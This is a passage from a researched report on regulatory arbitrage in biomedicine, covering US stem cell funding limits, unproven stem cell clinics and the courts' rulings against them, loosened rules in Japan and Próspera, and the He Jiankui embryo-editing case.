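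Donors and foreign partners probably began the recovery, and state programmes then enlarged it. Furman and colleagues date the recovery to 2004, before any state had paid out research grants, but Vakili and colleagues describe American work as lagging until state funding arrived in 2005.

State money also changed where the research took place. Vakili and colleagues compared five states that began funding in 2005 or 2006, two that began in 2007 or 2008, and the states that never did. Publications followed similar trends in all three groups until about 2007, then rose steeply in the first group and declined in the states without funding. California ended up with 30 per cent of American publications in the field and Massachusetts with 12 per cent. Both states were already strong in biology, so their funding does not explain all of their lead, but the divergence after the grants began suggests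 that it explains some.

### American output over the whole decade

Vakili and colleagues found no significant overall effect of the policy on American research. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. They compared the locations of these papers' authors with those of researchers in other stem cell work and in RNA interference. They classed ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, as "constrained", and 34, including Britain, Israel and China, as "flexible". The table gives each group's share of publications since the late 1990s.

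| Authors based in | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cell research | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share of embryonic research was equal to the American share of one of the other two fields and higher than that of the other. If the policy had caused lasting damage, the share of embryonic research should have been lower than both. Counting other stem cell research from 1980 raises the American share of that field to 31 per cent but does not change the result.

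The constrained countries had a much larger deficit, with a share of embryonic stem cell research less than half their share of either comparison field. National prohibitions and strict conditions on the research itself were thus associated with a far larger loss than the American limits on one source of funding. This comparison is rough because Vakili and colleagues gave each country a single label for the whole period, even if its rules changed. The figures also do not show that German or Japanese projects moved to Britain or Israel. Because shares sum to 100%, a fall in one group's share raises another's even if its scientists stayed at home and studied adult cells.

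Between 2002 and 2010, American scientists also coauthored embryonic stem cell papers with colleagues in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in constrained ones. In the comparison fields, the ratio was 1.5. Vakili and colleagues suggest that these collaborations may have been a hedge against the restrictions at home.

But the supply of partners can explain most of that difference. Based on the shares in the table, flexible countries produced about 4.9 times as many embryonic stem cell papers as constrained ones, and about 1.5 times as many papers in each comparison field. Americans who chose foreign partners at random would have had roughly the same ratios. This is only a rough check, because joint papers also count towards each country's share, but it suggests that the ratio of 3.9 is due more to the scarcity of embryonic stem cell scientists in places like Germany and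 Japan than to Americans seeking out lenient rules.

There is better evidence that some foreign governments and scientists saw the US limits as an opportunity. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews that Dominique McMahon conducted in China, India and Brazil for a doctoral thesis. In each country, several interviewees considered regenerative medicine a strategic field partly because the United States and others were reluctant to pursue embryonic research. Research that starts abroad for this reason would not have started there under a more generous American policy, even though no American project or scientist moved.

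### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement comes mostly from how the studies treat time. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells worldwide in the five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2 per cent of the papers they analysed. American output could have halved in those years without visibly changing the American share for the decade. Furman and colleagues estimated each year separately and stopped in 2007, so the early drop dominates their result.

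They also measured different things. Furman and colleagues counted citations to the 16 founding papers. This gave them many more observations in the early years but included work that the policy did not restrict, since a citing paper may be a review or a study of mouse cells. Vakili and colleagues counted papers on human embryonic stem cells, which is closer to the research the policy restricted but leaves very little to compare before 2004.

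The two teams also counted international papers differently, but this matters less. Vakili and colleagues credited a joint paper to every country involved, so an experiment that an American team had moved to Israel could still count as American. Furman and colleagues normally used the address of one main author, but they found a similar decline and recovery when they counted every paper with an American author.

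The two results are compatible if the policy delayed American work for a few years while the field was small, and American scientists then caught up as it grew. A delay can still matter, because laboratories that start early gain experience, train students and attract the next round of funding. But the evidence does not support the fear, common in the early 2000s, that the United States would fall behind permanently.

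### Derivation, the step the policy targeted

Totals for the whole field can hide a change in the kind of research people do. Moon and Cho (2014), whose results Vakili and colleagues report, separated papers on deriving new lines from papers on turning existing cells into specialised tissue or using them in medicine. American derivation research fell by 6.12 per cent relative to the country's overall performance in the field. Countries with flexible policies moved the other way, and from 2002 to 2005 their share of derivation research was 17.8 per cent higher than their share of embryonic stem cell research overall.

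American scientists' work with colleagues in countries with flexible policies was also disproportionately on deriving new stem cell lines. This is stronger evidence of displacement than the general pattern of collaboration, because the federal limits restricted work on new lines most, whereas a shortage of German or Japanese partners would have affected every topic. Even so, derivation made up less than a tenth of publications, so a 6 per cent fall in it barely affects the total.

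Dickey-Wicker had barred federal money for deriving stem cell lines since 1996. The Bush policy of 2001 made new lines less valuable, because scientists on federal grants could not use any line derived after the cut-off. Private laboratories could still derive lines, but they had fewer potential users in the United States. This discouraged derivation, although not enough to stop laboratories with other customers or other sources of money.

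### Job offers and actual moves

Newspapers at the time worried that scientists themselves would leave. In a survey published in 2006, the policy researcher Aaron Levine found that American stem cell scientists had received more job offers, particularly from abroad, than colleagues in less contested fields. A later survey by Levine found that embryonic stem cell researchers preferred states they saw as less restrictive. The offers show that foreign universities were recruiting, but neither finding shows that scientists moved, which may mean giving up a laboratory, a team and a spouse's job.

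A later analysis tracked scientists' actual moves from 1998 to 2008, using the addresses on their papers in MEDLINE, a database of medical publications. It compared embryonic stem cell researchers who changed city with other life scientists who did the same. Among the stem cell researchers who moved, the estimated chance of going abroad jumped in 2003 and soon fell back. The jump was within the margin of error, so it is at most weak evidence that the Bush policy drove researchers out of the country.

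Proposition 71 had a clearer effect. Among embryonic stem cell researchers outside California who moved to a new city, the estimated chance of choosing California rose from about 5 per cent in 2003 to 12 per cent in 2006, then fell to about 7 per cent. Researchers already in California became less likely to leave. Moves abroad fell as moves to California rose, so California may have drawn scientists who would otherwise have gone abroad, but the numbers are too small to establish this.

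The policy had little overall effect on relocation, partly because many of these scientists already worked in states that supported the research. Money and parts of projects evidently moved more readily than people did. The method misses some responses to the policy. A student who chose another field in 2002 never appears in the data as an embryonic stem cell researcher, and a professor who stayed in Ohio while a partner in Israel did the restricted experiments does not count as having moved.

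### From the 2009 repeal to the 2026 pause

In March 2009 President Barack Obama ended the Bush policy by executive order. NIH replaced the cut-off date for deriving eligible lines with ethical guidelines on how laboratories obtained the embryos. It also set up a public registry of approved lines, and the first new lines qualified that December. Dickey-Wicker remained in force, so laboratories still needed non-federal money to derive lines.

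The registry has since stopped growing. NIH (2026) announced on 23 January that it was pausing the review of new lines while it assessed whether researchers still needed embryonic stem cells. The 503 lines already on the registry, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to disease, remain eligible for federally funded research. NIH says laboratories had been submitting fewer lines and it had approved the last one in December 2023. Its support for embryonic stem cell research had levelled off since 2019, while support for induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists make by reprogramming adult cells, was rising.

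In practice the pause works like a much looser version of the 2001 cut-off date. Scientists can use 503 lines instead of about sixty, and no line had been added to the registry in the two years before the pause began. Any displacement so far is therefore likely to be small and to affect laboratories that need a particular new line, such as one with a rare mutation.

Some officials appear to want a larger change. In NIH's announcement of the consultation, Deputy Health Secretary Jim O'Neil argued that Americans deserve "better alternatives to human embryonic stem cells". NIH had also decided to stop supporting research on fetal tissue from elective abortions. The ISSCR urged NIH to keep investing in embryonic stem cells, and FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, called for an end to the pause (Randolph, 2026, *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*). Opponents of the research,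 including the anti-abortion Charlotte Lozier Institute, welcomed the review (*Public Comment*, 2026). The consultation closed on 24 April, and no decision appears to have followed by the end of 2026.

If NIH eventually withdrew its money from the existing lines as well, the record after 2001 suggests that rich universities would replace much of it within a few years and that others would struggle. But scientists can now use induced pluripotent cells, which were not available in 2001 and can do many of the same jobs without an embryo. A new restriction would therefore probably lead more scientists to switch to these cells than to move abroad.

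## How unproven stem cell clinics avoid regulators

The limits on federal money drove few American scientists abroad, partly because moving could mean losing a laboratory and a team. Patients can travel much more easily, since they need only the fee and a plane ticket to get a treatment that doctors at home are not allowed to offer. Some clinics that sell stem cell treatments have set up in countries with looser rules, but many more have stayed where they were and argued that the rules do not cover what they sell.

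An unproven stem cell intervention is a treatment that a clinic sells without an adequate trial showing that it works for the patient's condition. The term excludes bone marrow transplants for blood cancers, which are well established. *An analysis of stem cell training programs for physicians in the US* describes a mostly online, international market aimed at older adults with chronic conditions such as arthritis. The cells usually come from the patient's own fat or bone marrow, or from donated umbilical cords, so the main concern is harm to patients rather than the destruction of embryos.

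### Counting clinics and injuries

The latest full count of American clinics is from March 2021. *The American stem cell sell in 2021* (Turner, 2021) found 1,480 businesses advertising unproven stem cell treatments at 2,754 clinics. Turner searched the web and Google Maps repeatedly over five years, set alerts for new businesses and read their websites. In 2016 he and the biologist Paul Knoepfler had found 351 businesses and 570 clinics. Turner acknowledges that better searching explains part of the increase, but many of the businesses had announced their openings between the two counts. He found businesses through their advertising, so his count misses clinics that find patients by word of mouth, and he did not count patients. In 2026 he had no newer count but said that the market had grown, according to *FT*, an account of a Financial Times investigation by the Romanian broadcaster Antena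 3.

Nobody knows how often these treatments injure people. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research organisation, found 360 reports of infections, blindness, tumours and other harms between 2004 and September 2020, according to Mother Jones' *RFK Jr. wants to end the “war” on unproven treatments* (2026). *Regulatory and policy tools to address unproven stem cell interventions in Canada* cites a 2018 review that used only news reports and scientific papers and found 35 cases of complications or death. A report does not prove that the cells caused the injury, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, thinks the reports it receives probably understate the number of injuries. Nobody can calculate an injury rate from either count without knowing how many people were treated.

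Some individual cases show clear harm. In 2015 a Florida clinic treated three women for macular degeneration, an eye disease, and left all three with severe vision loss. A year later Doris Tyler paid $8,900 for a clinic in Georgia to inject her own stem cells into her eyes. Both retinas detached, and within months she was permanently blind.

### Choosing a country

The Institute for Cellular Medicine operated in India, Mexico and Costa Rica before it set up in Panama. Costa Rica's health ministry had ordered it to stop its stem cell treatments in 2010. In *Unproven stem cell-based interventions marketed as treatments in Panama*, Solis, Quintana and colleagues (2026) searched for clinic websites and found six businesses selling stem cell treatments in Panama as of October 2025. They charged between $5,000 and $50,000, and all six sold packages that combined treatment with services such as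 flights, accommodation and tours.

A company can also move only the injections abroad. Celltex, a Texas company, grew patients' cells in a Houston-area laboratory, and doctors in Texas injected the cells until the FDA objected in 2012. Celltex kept the laboratory and arranged for doctors in Mexico to give the injections.

The phrase "stem cell tourism" exaggerates how much of the trade depends on travel. Turner cites studies of online advertising that found more sellers in the United States than in any other country, including the former main destinations, so most American sellers evidently did not need to leave the country.

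### Whether a patient's own cells are a drug

The FDA has three levels of oversight for human cells and tissues. At the top level, a product needs approval as a drug, which requires clinical trials. The middle level covers cells that a clinic has only "minimally manipulated" and that meet several other conditions. These cells need only comply with rules against spreading infection. At the lowest level, tissue that a surgeon removes from a patient and puts back during the same operation is exempt from FDA oversight. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) reports that a growing number of clinics tried to use this exemption for cells taken from fat.

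The clinics' usual product was stromal vascular fraction. A doctor removes fat by liposuction, digests it with enzymes for half an hour, and spins it in a centrifuge to separate out the fat cells. Filtering then leaves a liquid that contains stem cells, other cells and debris. The patient can receive it that day by injection, drip or inhaled mist.

In 2018 the FDA sued US Stem Cell, the company behind the Florida clinic that had treated the three women, and the California Stem Cell Treatment Center, which ran two clinics. The center's founders also led the Cell Surgical Network, which included the Georgia clinic that treated Tyler. Doctors who joined agreed to follow the network's protocol and bought its cell-processing machine for about $30,000. In both cases the courts had to decide whether the liquid was a drug and, if so, whether the same-surgery exemption applied.

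The Scientist's *Judge Says FDA Can Stop Clinic from Selling Stem Cell Treatments* reports that a federal judge in Florida ruled in June 2019 that the FDA was entitled to a permanent injunction. An appeals court agreed in 2021. The California trial judge ruled against the FDA, holding that the doctors were practising medicine, not manufacturing pharmaceuticals, and that the exemption covered same-day treatment because the process did not alter the cells.

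The Ninth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in September 2024 (*United States v. California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc*). The judges relied on the statute, which defines a drug as an article intended to treat disease or affect the body. The clinics had advertised their liquid for dozens of conditions, from arthritis to Alzheimer's. The majority also held that the exemption applies only when the surgeon puts back the same thing that was removed, and these doctors had removed fat and put back something else. The third judge thought the exemption was ambiguous and ruled for the FDA because she had to defer to the agency's reasonable reading of its own regulation.

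On 14 October 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the clinics' appeal (SCOTUSblog, *California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc. v. United States*, 2025). Mother Jones describes this as effectively siding with the FDA, but the refusal leaves the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force in the western states without settling the legal question nationwide. According to the law firm Cooley (2024), three federal appeals courts now agree with the FDA, and none of the later reports mentions one that disagrees.

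The rulings matter most to sellers of cells from fat, who made up 437 of the 1,480 businesses Turner counted. Sellers of donated birth tissue cannot use the same-surgery exemption, because the tissue comes from someone else. *Beyond Extracellular Vesicle (EV) Hype* describes companies that instead try to place such products in the lightly regulated middle level. The FDA answered in one warning letter, *Dynamic Stem Cell Therapy* (2026), that turning an umbilical cord into something a doctor can inject is more than minimal manipulation. After so many rulings and letters, clinics that still sell these products without approval are mostly breaking the law rather than using gaps in it.

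### Selling a treatment as research

The California clinics called their work "patient-funded investigational research". A single treatment typically cost $8,900, and a set of twelve cost $41,500. The clinics treated thousands of people, and doctors in the network agreed to share data with one another. But a drug's maker has to show in clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective before selling it, and these clinics sold their treatment without doing that first.

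The Florida clinic's eye procedure had an entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government registry that lists studies without endorsing them. An entry there can make a sale look like a supervised experiment. Turner adds that these businesses may draw patients away from real trials, which matters most for rare diseases, where few people are eligible.

### State laws more lenient than federal law

In the United States, the federal government regulates drugs and the states regulate medical practice, so clinics can try to use one set of rules to avoid the other. Florida has gone furthest in using this division. Since July 2025, its doctors have been allowed to treat orthopaedic conditions, wounds and pain with stem cell therapies that the FDA has not approved. The cells must come from an accredited facility registered with the FDA and may not come from an aborted fetus or embryo. Doctors must tell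 patients in writing that the FDA has not approved the treatment and get their signed consent.

Florida's market existed before the law. Turner found 333 clinics there in 2021, more than in Texas, which has about seven million more people. The law covers the most popular use, pain relief, which some 85 per cent of American sellers claimed to provide.

Utah passed a law on placental stem cells in 2024. Montana took a broader approach in 2025 and agreed to license clinics that sell experimental drugs after only an initial safety trial. Mother Jones reported that several other states had introduced bills by January 2026 to let clinics offer such drugs. California and some other states require clinics to disclose that a therapy lacks FDA approval.

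None of these state laws changes federal law. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that states' authority over medicine prevents the FDA from regulating these treatments, so a doctor who follows Florida's law may still be selling an unapproved drug. The state law mainly protects the doctor from discipline by the state medical board. The patient's protection then depends on whether the FDA chooses to act.

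That is less certain than the court victories suggest. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary who oversees the FDA, has promised to end its "war" on alternative medicine and says that a stem cell treatment in Antigua helped his voice. The Week's *Unproven, experimental stem cell treatments for autistic children are on the rise* reported that the agency had taken no action for 18 months. This is wrong if warning letters count as action, because the FDA sent one to Dynamic Stem Cell Therapy, a Nevada clinic, in February 2026 and another to an Arizona company in August (*R3 Medical Companies*, 2026). But letters are the agency's mildest form of enforcement.

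### Rules as an asset in a collaboration

Governments and universities can also use lenient rules to attract partners. Sleeboom-Faulkner (2025), in *Regulatory Brokerage and Its Regulatory Violence*, calls this regulatory brokerage, meaning the use of regulation to gain a competitive edge in scientific collaboration or politics. For example, one partner might provide money or equipment for an experiment that the other can host in a country that allows it.

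Her first case is a joint venture that Japanese scientists and companies set up in the Indian city of Chennai in 2005, with an Indian-born surgeon who worked in Japan. Japanese rules were strict and slow. The venture processed cells for Indian hospitals and left the hospitals to apply for permission to use them, so it did not need permission itself. The national committee that was supposed to approve such treatments worked poorly, and many hospitals and clinics went ahead without authorisation.

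In the second case, Kawasaki Heavy Industries wanted a clinical trial to show what its cell-processing robot could do. It considered Japan's regulation too slow, and in 2012 it made an agreement with Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok. A semi-governmental Japanese agency supported the deal, although Sleeboom-Faulkner thinks it violated the spirit of Japan's own rules. The Thai scientists understood why Kawasaki was offering them the equipment, and said they did not want their regulators to show favouritism because that would damage the country's scientific reputation. Sleeboom-Faulkner leaves open whether Kawasaki gained anything from the more lenient rules.

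These interviews are better evidence of motive than a count of clinics, because people involved explained why they chose a country. Cost and medical need also differed between the countries, but Sleeboom-Faulkner judges that the Chennai venture could not have operated as it did if the rules had been the same.

### Japan and Próspera compete for business

Japan then loosened its own rules. Under laws passed in 2013 and in force since November 2014, a company can sell a regenerative product for a limited time once it has shown that the product is safe and probably works. The company must collect further evidence during that time. According to *Global Diversification in Medicine Regulation*, the initial tests may involve as few as ten patients. Public health insurance helps pay for the products.

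Sleeboom-Faulkner attributes the change largely to competition. Officials wanted venture capital, foreign companies and the prestige of being first to treat patients. Teruo Okano, a scientist who had founded a company to sell sheets of living cells, lobbied for the new laws while he was acting head of the government's medical innovation office. Foreign companies responded with purchases and partnerships. But she considers the word "deregulation" partly misleading, because paperwork increased and every stem cell clinic in Japan now has to register.

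HeartSheet, a heart treatment made from a patient's own muscle cells, received conditional approval in September 2015. In 2024 a government panel concluded that the follow-up data did not show that it worked, and its maker, Terumo, withdrew it. Collategene, a gene therapy for blocked leg arteries, also left the market that year. The conditional route did eventually remove products that were not shown to work, but patients received HeartSheet for years before anyone knew whether it helped them.

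Próspera, a privately run city on the Honduran island of Roatán, advertises a "flexible" regulatory system and business taxes as low as 1 per cent. It has attracted more than 300 companies. Pharmaceutical Technology profiles two that work on gene therapies against ageing. Minicircle opened a trial site there in 2021 but kept its headquarters in Texas. Unlimited Bio began selling a gene therapy within six months of incorporating in the city. It relied on a 2011 Russian approval for a different use, treating poor circulation in the legs. Some companies that want to edit human embryos have also taken an interest in Honduras.

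Ivan Morgunov, the head of Unlimited Bio, says most of its patients come from abroad and doubts that American or European regulators would approve a treatment based on data from Próspera. So a company there can sell to people who travel, but it would probably have to repeat its trials to enter the largest markets. The city's position is also insecure because Honduras repealed the law behind such zones in 2022 and its Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera kept operating and brought a claim against Honduras for nearly $11 billion.

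### An embryo made in New York and transferred in Mexico

John Zhang's team used the border differently, by splitting one procedure between New York and Mexico. The patient carried a mutation in her mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and had lost two children to the resulting disease. In New York, the team moved the nuclear DNA from her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria and fertilised it with her husband's sperm. The team then transferred the embryo to her in Mexico, and she gave birth to a boy in April 2016.

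The FDA already required its permission for such a procedure in the United States. In December 2015, a few months after the transfer, Congress barred the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an embryo that has a heritable genetic modification, and it has kept the ban in place since. The FDA applies the ban to mitochondrial replacement. In August 2017 the agency wrote to Zhang that he could not lawfully perform the procedure in the United States or export embryos for it, and objected that his companies were still advertising it. The FDA appears to have imposed no penalty.

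The FDA could claim authority because Zhang's team had made the embryo in New York and sent it abroad. It had no comparable claim to authority over the transfer in Mexico. Zhang later formed a venture with a fertility clinic in Kyiv to offer mitochondrial replacement to foreign patients there. If the clinic also makes the embryos in Ukraine, no embryo has to leave the United States.

### What stopped sales and what moved them

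Warnings have had little visible effect. From 2017 to 2021 the FDA largely refrained from enforcement so that companies could find out whether their products needed approval. It sent 38 formal letters and contacted about 400 other businesses. Few companies reportedly sought its advice, and Turner suggests that many saw the period as a good time to start selling. After the period ended, most of the businesses he had identified were still in the market. The Financial Times investigation found that many clinics responded to warnings by creating new websites and making their marketing vaguer.

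An injunction is much stronger, because a company that ignores one is in contempt of court. But it binds only the company named in it, and each of the two American lawsuits took years. A company can also comply by moving abroad. Regenerative Sciences, a Colorado company, lost a similar case over cultured bone marrow cells in 2014, and an affiliated clinic in the Cayman Islands now sells a cultured-cell treatment that the company cannot offer in the United States.

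Restrictions on advertising look more promising. Australia narrowed its exemption for patients' own cells in 2018 and banned advertising the treatments to the public. Canada's health department announced in 2019 that most such products are drugs and told clinics to stop selling them. Solis and colleagues report that regulatory action in the two countries noticeably shrank the market and curbed its claims. But researchers usually measure this market by searching for advertisements, so a ban would lower the count even if some clinics continued quietly. Even then, fewer patients would probably find those clinics, because clinics that sell to strangers depend on publicity.

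Such rules also need enforcement. Panama already prohibits false medical advertising, and its national research ethics committee sent the health ministry six notices about stem cell sellers between 2015 and 2024. In 2025 the committee sent another notice listing all six, because the ministry had acted on none.

Professional discipline could work in principle, because losing a medical licence harms a doctor much more than losing one product. But there is little evidence that medical boards have used it widely against these clinics, and they have no power over doctors who practise under a foreign licence.

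### Approval for research does not cover a service

Panama requires its national ethics committee to review every stem cell study. The committee has received no proposal for a stem cell trial since 2018, while the number of businesses selling stem cell treatments has grown. Solis and colleagues, nearly all of them committee members, think the sellers may be avoiding review. Panamanian law already forbids most of these sales, so weak enforcement is also to blame. India's 2013 guidelines had a similar gap. They allowed stem cell treatments only in research, but mainly universities and state hospitals followed them, while private clinics kept offering treatments. In January 2026 India's Supreme Court restricted the service itself, ruling that doctors may not offer stem cells as a treatment for autism.

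If a review begins only when someone proposes a study, a business can avoid it by never proposing one. Likewise, an approval requirement for brain emulation that applied only to research would not cover a company that sold emulations to customers.

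## The He Jiankui case and the embryo-editing companies looking abroad

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. They are the first people known to carry edited genes they could pass on to their children. He did the work in his home country, against its rules and with a forged approval, yet people often cite the case as jurisdiction shopping because he had trained in the United States, where the FDA is barred from approving such an experiment.

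Several American companies have since announced plans to edit embryos, and some have looked at countries where they might be able to start a pregnancy. Their choices are better evidence than He Jiankui's of whether strict rules move this work abroad.

### Training, money and volunteers

He earned his doctorate at Rice University in Texas under the biophysicist Michael Deem, then joined Stephen Quake's lab at Stanford. In 2012 he returned to China to work at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, where he also founded a DNA-sequencing company.

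He used CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point. The cell repairs the cut, often with small errors that disable the gene. He chose CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells, hoping to produce children who would resist the virus. The medical case was weak because fertility clinics could already wash the sperm of a man with HIV, which makes it very unlikely that he will infect the mother or the child.

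It is still unclear who paid for He Jiankui's experiment. He said he had covered the patients' medical costs himself and used university start-up money for some of the sequencing. Investigators in Guangdong province also said in January 2019 that he had raised the money himself. A month later, the American news site STAT reported that project documents listed three Chinese state institutions as funders.

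He Jiankui found volunteers through a Chinese support group for people with HIV. His team recruited eight couples in which the man had tested positive, according to *China Focus* (2019), a report on his criminal trial by the state news agency Xinhua. Two of the women became pregnant and had three babies between them.

### Forged papers that nobody checked

Since 2003, China's health ministry had forbidden fertility clinics to alter the genes of embryos they meant to implant, so an honest ethics committee should have refused He's project. Prosecutors showed that his team had fabricated an ethics certificate, and the hospital named on it had already denied approving anything.

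Chinese rules also barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, and the Guangdong investigators found that He Jiankui had arranged for other people to give blood in the volunteers' place. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*, the court found that he had given false information to the doctors who performed the transfers, so they unknowingly implanted edited embryos. His team did not enter the study in China's public trial registry until 8 November 2018, more than a year after recruitment began.

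A call from the clinic to the ethics committee would probably have exposed the certificate as forged. The doctors who transferred the embryos controlled the last step before pregnancy, but they relied on what He's team told them. A review requirement for brain emulation would have the same weakness if the company running the computers accepted a copy of an approval without checking with the reviewers that they had issued it.

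The official account warrants some caution. The court held the trial behind closed doors, according to a New York Times story excerpted in KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*, so the public knows the evidence mainly through state media. All three defendants pleaded guilty, so the prosecution did not face a contested hearing. An account that blamed a lone forger also suited the institutions that had employed and promoted him. The hospital's early denial makes the forgery very likely, but it is less certain that no official knew of the project.

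### Colleagues who knew

Several American scientists learned of He's plans or results months before the public did. Matthew Porteus, a gene-therapy researcher at Stanford, heard about the project from He in February 2018 and objected strongly. That April, He emailed news of the first pregnancy to Quake and to Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company. Mello disapproved and asked not to be kept informed, but he remained an adviser until the story broke. Stanford later reviewed its staff's conduct and found that they had not taken part in the project.

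Deem, who was closer to the work, told the Associated Press that he had been present when some of the volunteers gave their consent, and He Jiankui's team listed him as an author of the unpublished manuscript. Deem's lawyers later denied that he had done any research on human subjects. Rice University opened an investigation but never published its findings.

None of these scientists told the public or, as far as anyone has shown, the Chinese authorities. They may have had understandable reasons. Researchers share unpublished work in confidence, and He told some of them that a hospital ethics committee had approved the trial, so the forged certificate reassured people abroad as well as the clinic. An American professor who doubted the approval would have had to work out which Chinese office to contact, and might have assumed that the local committee knew more.

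Their silence mattered because almost no other outsiders could have stopped the experiment. By February 2018 no embryo had produced a pregnancy, so a warning to the Chinese health ministry then might have prevented all three births.

### Exposure and the sentence

A reporter at MIT Technology Review found the trial registration and published the story on 25 November 2018. He Jiankui then released videos about the twins, and three days later he presented his data at a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong, where he mentioned a second pregnancy. The Chinese government suspended his work, and his university dismissed him in January 2019, after provincial investigators reported their findings.

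On 30 December 2019 a district court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli, from a medical institute in Guangdong, received two years, and Qin Jinzhou, from another, received a suspended sentence of 18 months. *'Superbabies' startup seeks funds for controversial gene editing push* (Alexander and Swetlitz, 2025) reports that He Jiankui was also banned for life from working in reproductive technology.

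The prosecutors had to rely on the crime of illegal medical practice, which applies only to people who are not qualified to practise medicine. They therefore stressed that none of the three defendants was qualified. The maximum sentence was three years when the patient had suffered no serious injury. If a licensed fertility doctor had knowingly carried out the same experiment, it is not obvious what crime a prosecutor could have charged.

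### How much relocation explains

Shenzhen offered He Jiankui a post, a laboratory and money for his company, which are ordinary reasons for a young scientist to go home. He cannot have moved to China to edit embryos, because scientists first showed that CRISPR could be programmed to edit DNA in 2012, the year he left Stanford, and nobody used it in human cells until afterwards.

China and the United States both prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, although the Chinese rule carried no specific criminal penalty. A treaty that gave the two countries identical rules would not have changed what He Jiankui was allowed to do. He would not have needed to forge an approval if local rules had permitted the work, so his case was one of concealment rather than regulatory arbitrage.

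The common reading has some support. A scientist who already lives where enforcement is weak doesn't need to travel, and He may have expected Chinese officials to forgive a success that brought the country prestige. Deem's involvement also resembles arbitrage by splitting, since an American took some part in an experiment he could not have carried out at home. But Deem had known He for a decade, and nobody has shown that Deem joined because the law was different in China.

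Weak checking explains far more of the He Jiankui case than regulatory arbitrage does. The trial went ahead because a clinic did not verify an approval, nobody confirmed whose blood was being tested, and colleagues who knew about the trial kept quiet. Tighter border rules would not have prevented any of these failures.

### China closes the gap in its criminal law

An amendment to China's criminal law that took effect in March 2021 created a specific offence of implanting an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The offence carries up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones, and it applies to licensed doctors too. China's civil code, which took effect in January 2021, also requires medical and scientific work on human genes and embryos to comply with the law and with ethical principles.

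Ethics review also became stricter. Since December 2023, an institution's own committee can no longer give final approval to certain high-risk research, including basic research that alters the genes of human embryos. A separate panel of experts must then review the project. The science ministry repeated in its 2024 guidelines that nobody may start a pregnancy with edited embryos. The second review makes a forged approval harder to pass off, but only if the clinic checks with the panel directly.

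These are the strongest measures that followed the case, because Chinese police and courts can enforce them. They still allow laboratory research within the 14-day limit.

Japan did the same more slowly. Its guidelines already prohibited using edited embryos for reproduction but set no penalty. According to UA.News' *Japonia wprowadzi kary za reprodukcyjną edycję genomu*, parliament passed a law on 17 July 2026 that makes transferring an edited embryo a crime from July 2027. Basic research may continue under binding ministry supervision. Tsutomu Sawai, a bioethicist at Hiroshima University, welcomed the law but warned that people might seek the procedure in countries with weaker rules, and he called for international coordination.

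### What the WHO and the scientific societies can enforce

The World Health Organization convened an expert committee after the He case, and in July 2021 the committee published a framework for governing human genome editing. The committee recommended an international registry open only to trials with ethics approval. It also proposed a confidential way to report research that might be illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe, and it wanted governments to cooperate when patients travel abroad for treatment or clinics move to attract them.

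The reporting proposal best addresses the failures in Shenzhen, because it would have given Porteus or Mello somewhere to send a warning. The registry addresses them less well, since He Jiankui registered his trial late and a scientist who intends to hide a trial can leave it out. A registry is more useful when a journal or funder refuses unregistered work.

The WHO cannot enforce any of this. It cannot inspect clinics or punish scientists, and governments may ignore its recommendations. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reported that the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson were still calling for standards with credible international oversight in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. This suggests that the 2021 framework had not provided such oversight.

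In May 2025 three gene and cell therapy societies, including the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Tim Hunt, the Alliance's chief executive, told Alexander and Swetlitz that the medical need was unclear. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that the three societies expected the necessary safety research to take much more than a decade.

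The societies can exclude a member or refuse a conference slot, and their opinion probably influences investors and possible recruits, but they cannot stop a company that doesn't want to join. Manhattan Genomics, one of the new American companies, rejected a moratorium outright. The Progress Educational Trust's *from nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes* quotes the company's argument that an American ban would "simply push it to countries with less regulatory oversight".

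Patent holders have more practical control over such companies. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses base editing and prime editing, two newer forms of CRISPR that change DNA without cutting both strands. The institute told Undark that its written licences forbid any use to modify the human germline, meaning eggs, sperm and embryos. A company that broke such a licence could lose its rights to the tool and face a lawsuit. But patents apply country by country, and a company might design an editor that falls outside them.

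### The US provision on edited embryos

Congress blocks FDA review of embryo editing through a provision of roughly 100 words in the agency's annual funding law, but it has never made editing an embryo a crime. Undark reports that the provision is nicknamed the Aderholt Amendment, after the congressman who introduced it.

The provision works through the ordinary procedure for testing new medicines. A company that wants to test a new product on people must first apply to the FDA, and may normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. The provision bars the FDA from acknowledging an application that involves an edited embryo, and the law treats that application as never received. The 30 days never start, so nobody in the United States can lawfully start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

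A company does not need the FDA's permission to experiment on embryos that stay in the laboratory, because there is no patient. The Dickey amendment restricts only federal money, so a privately funded company may edit human embryos and study the results unless state law forbids it.

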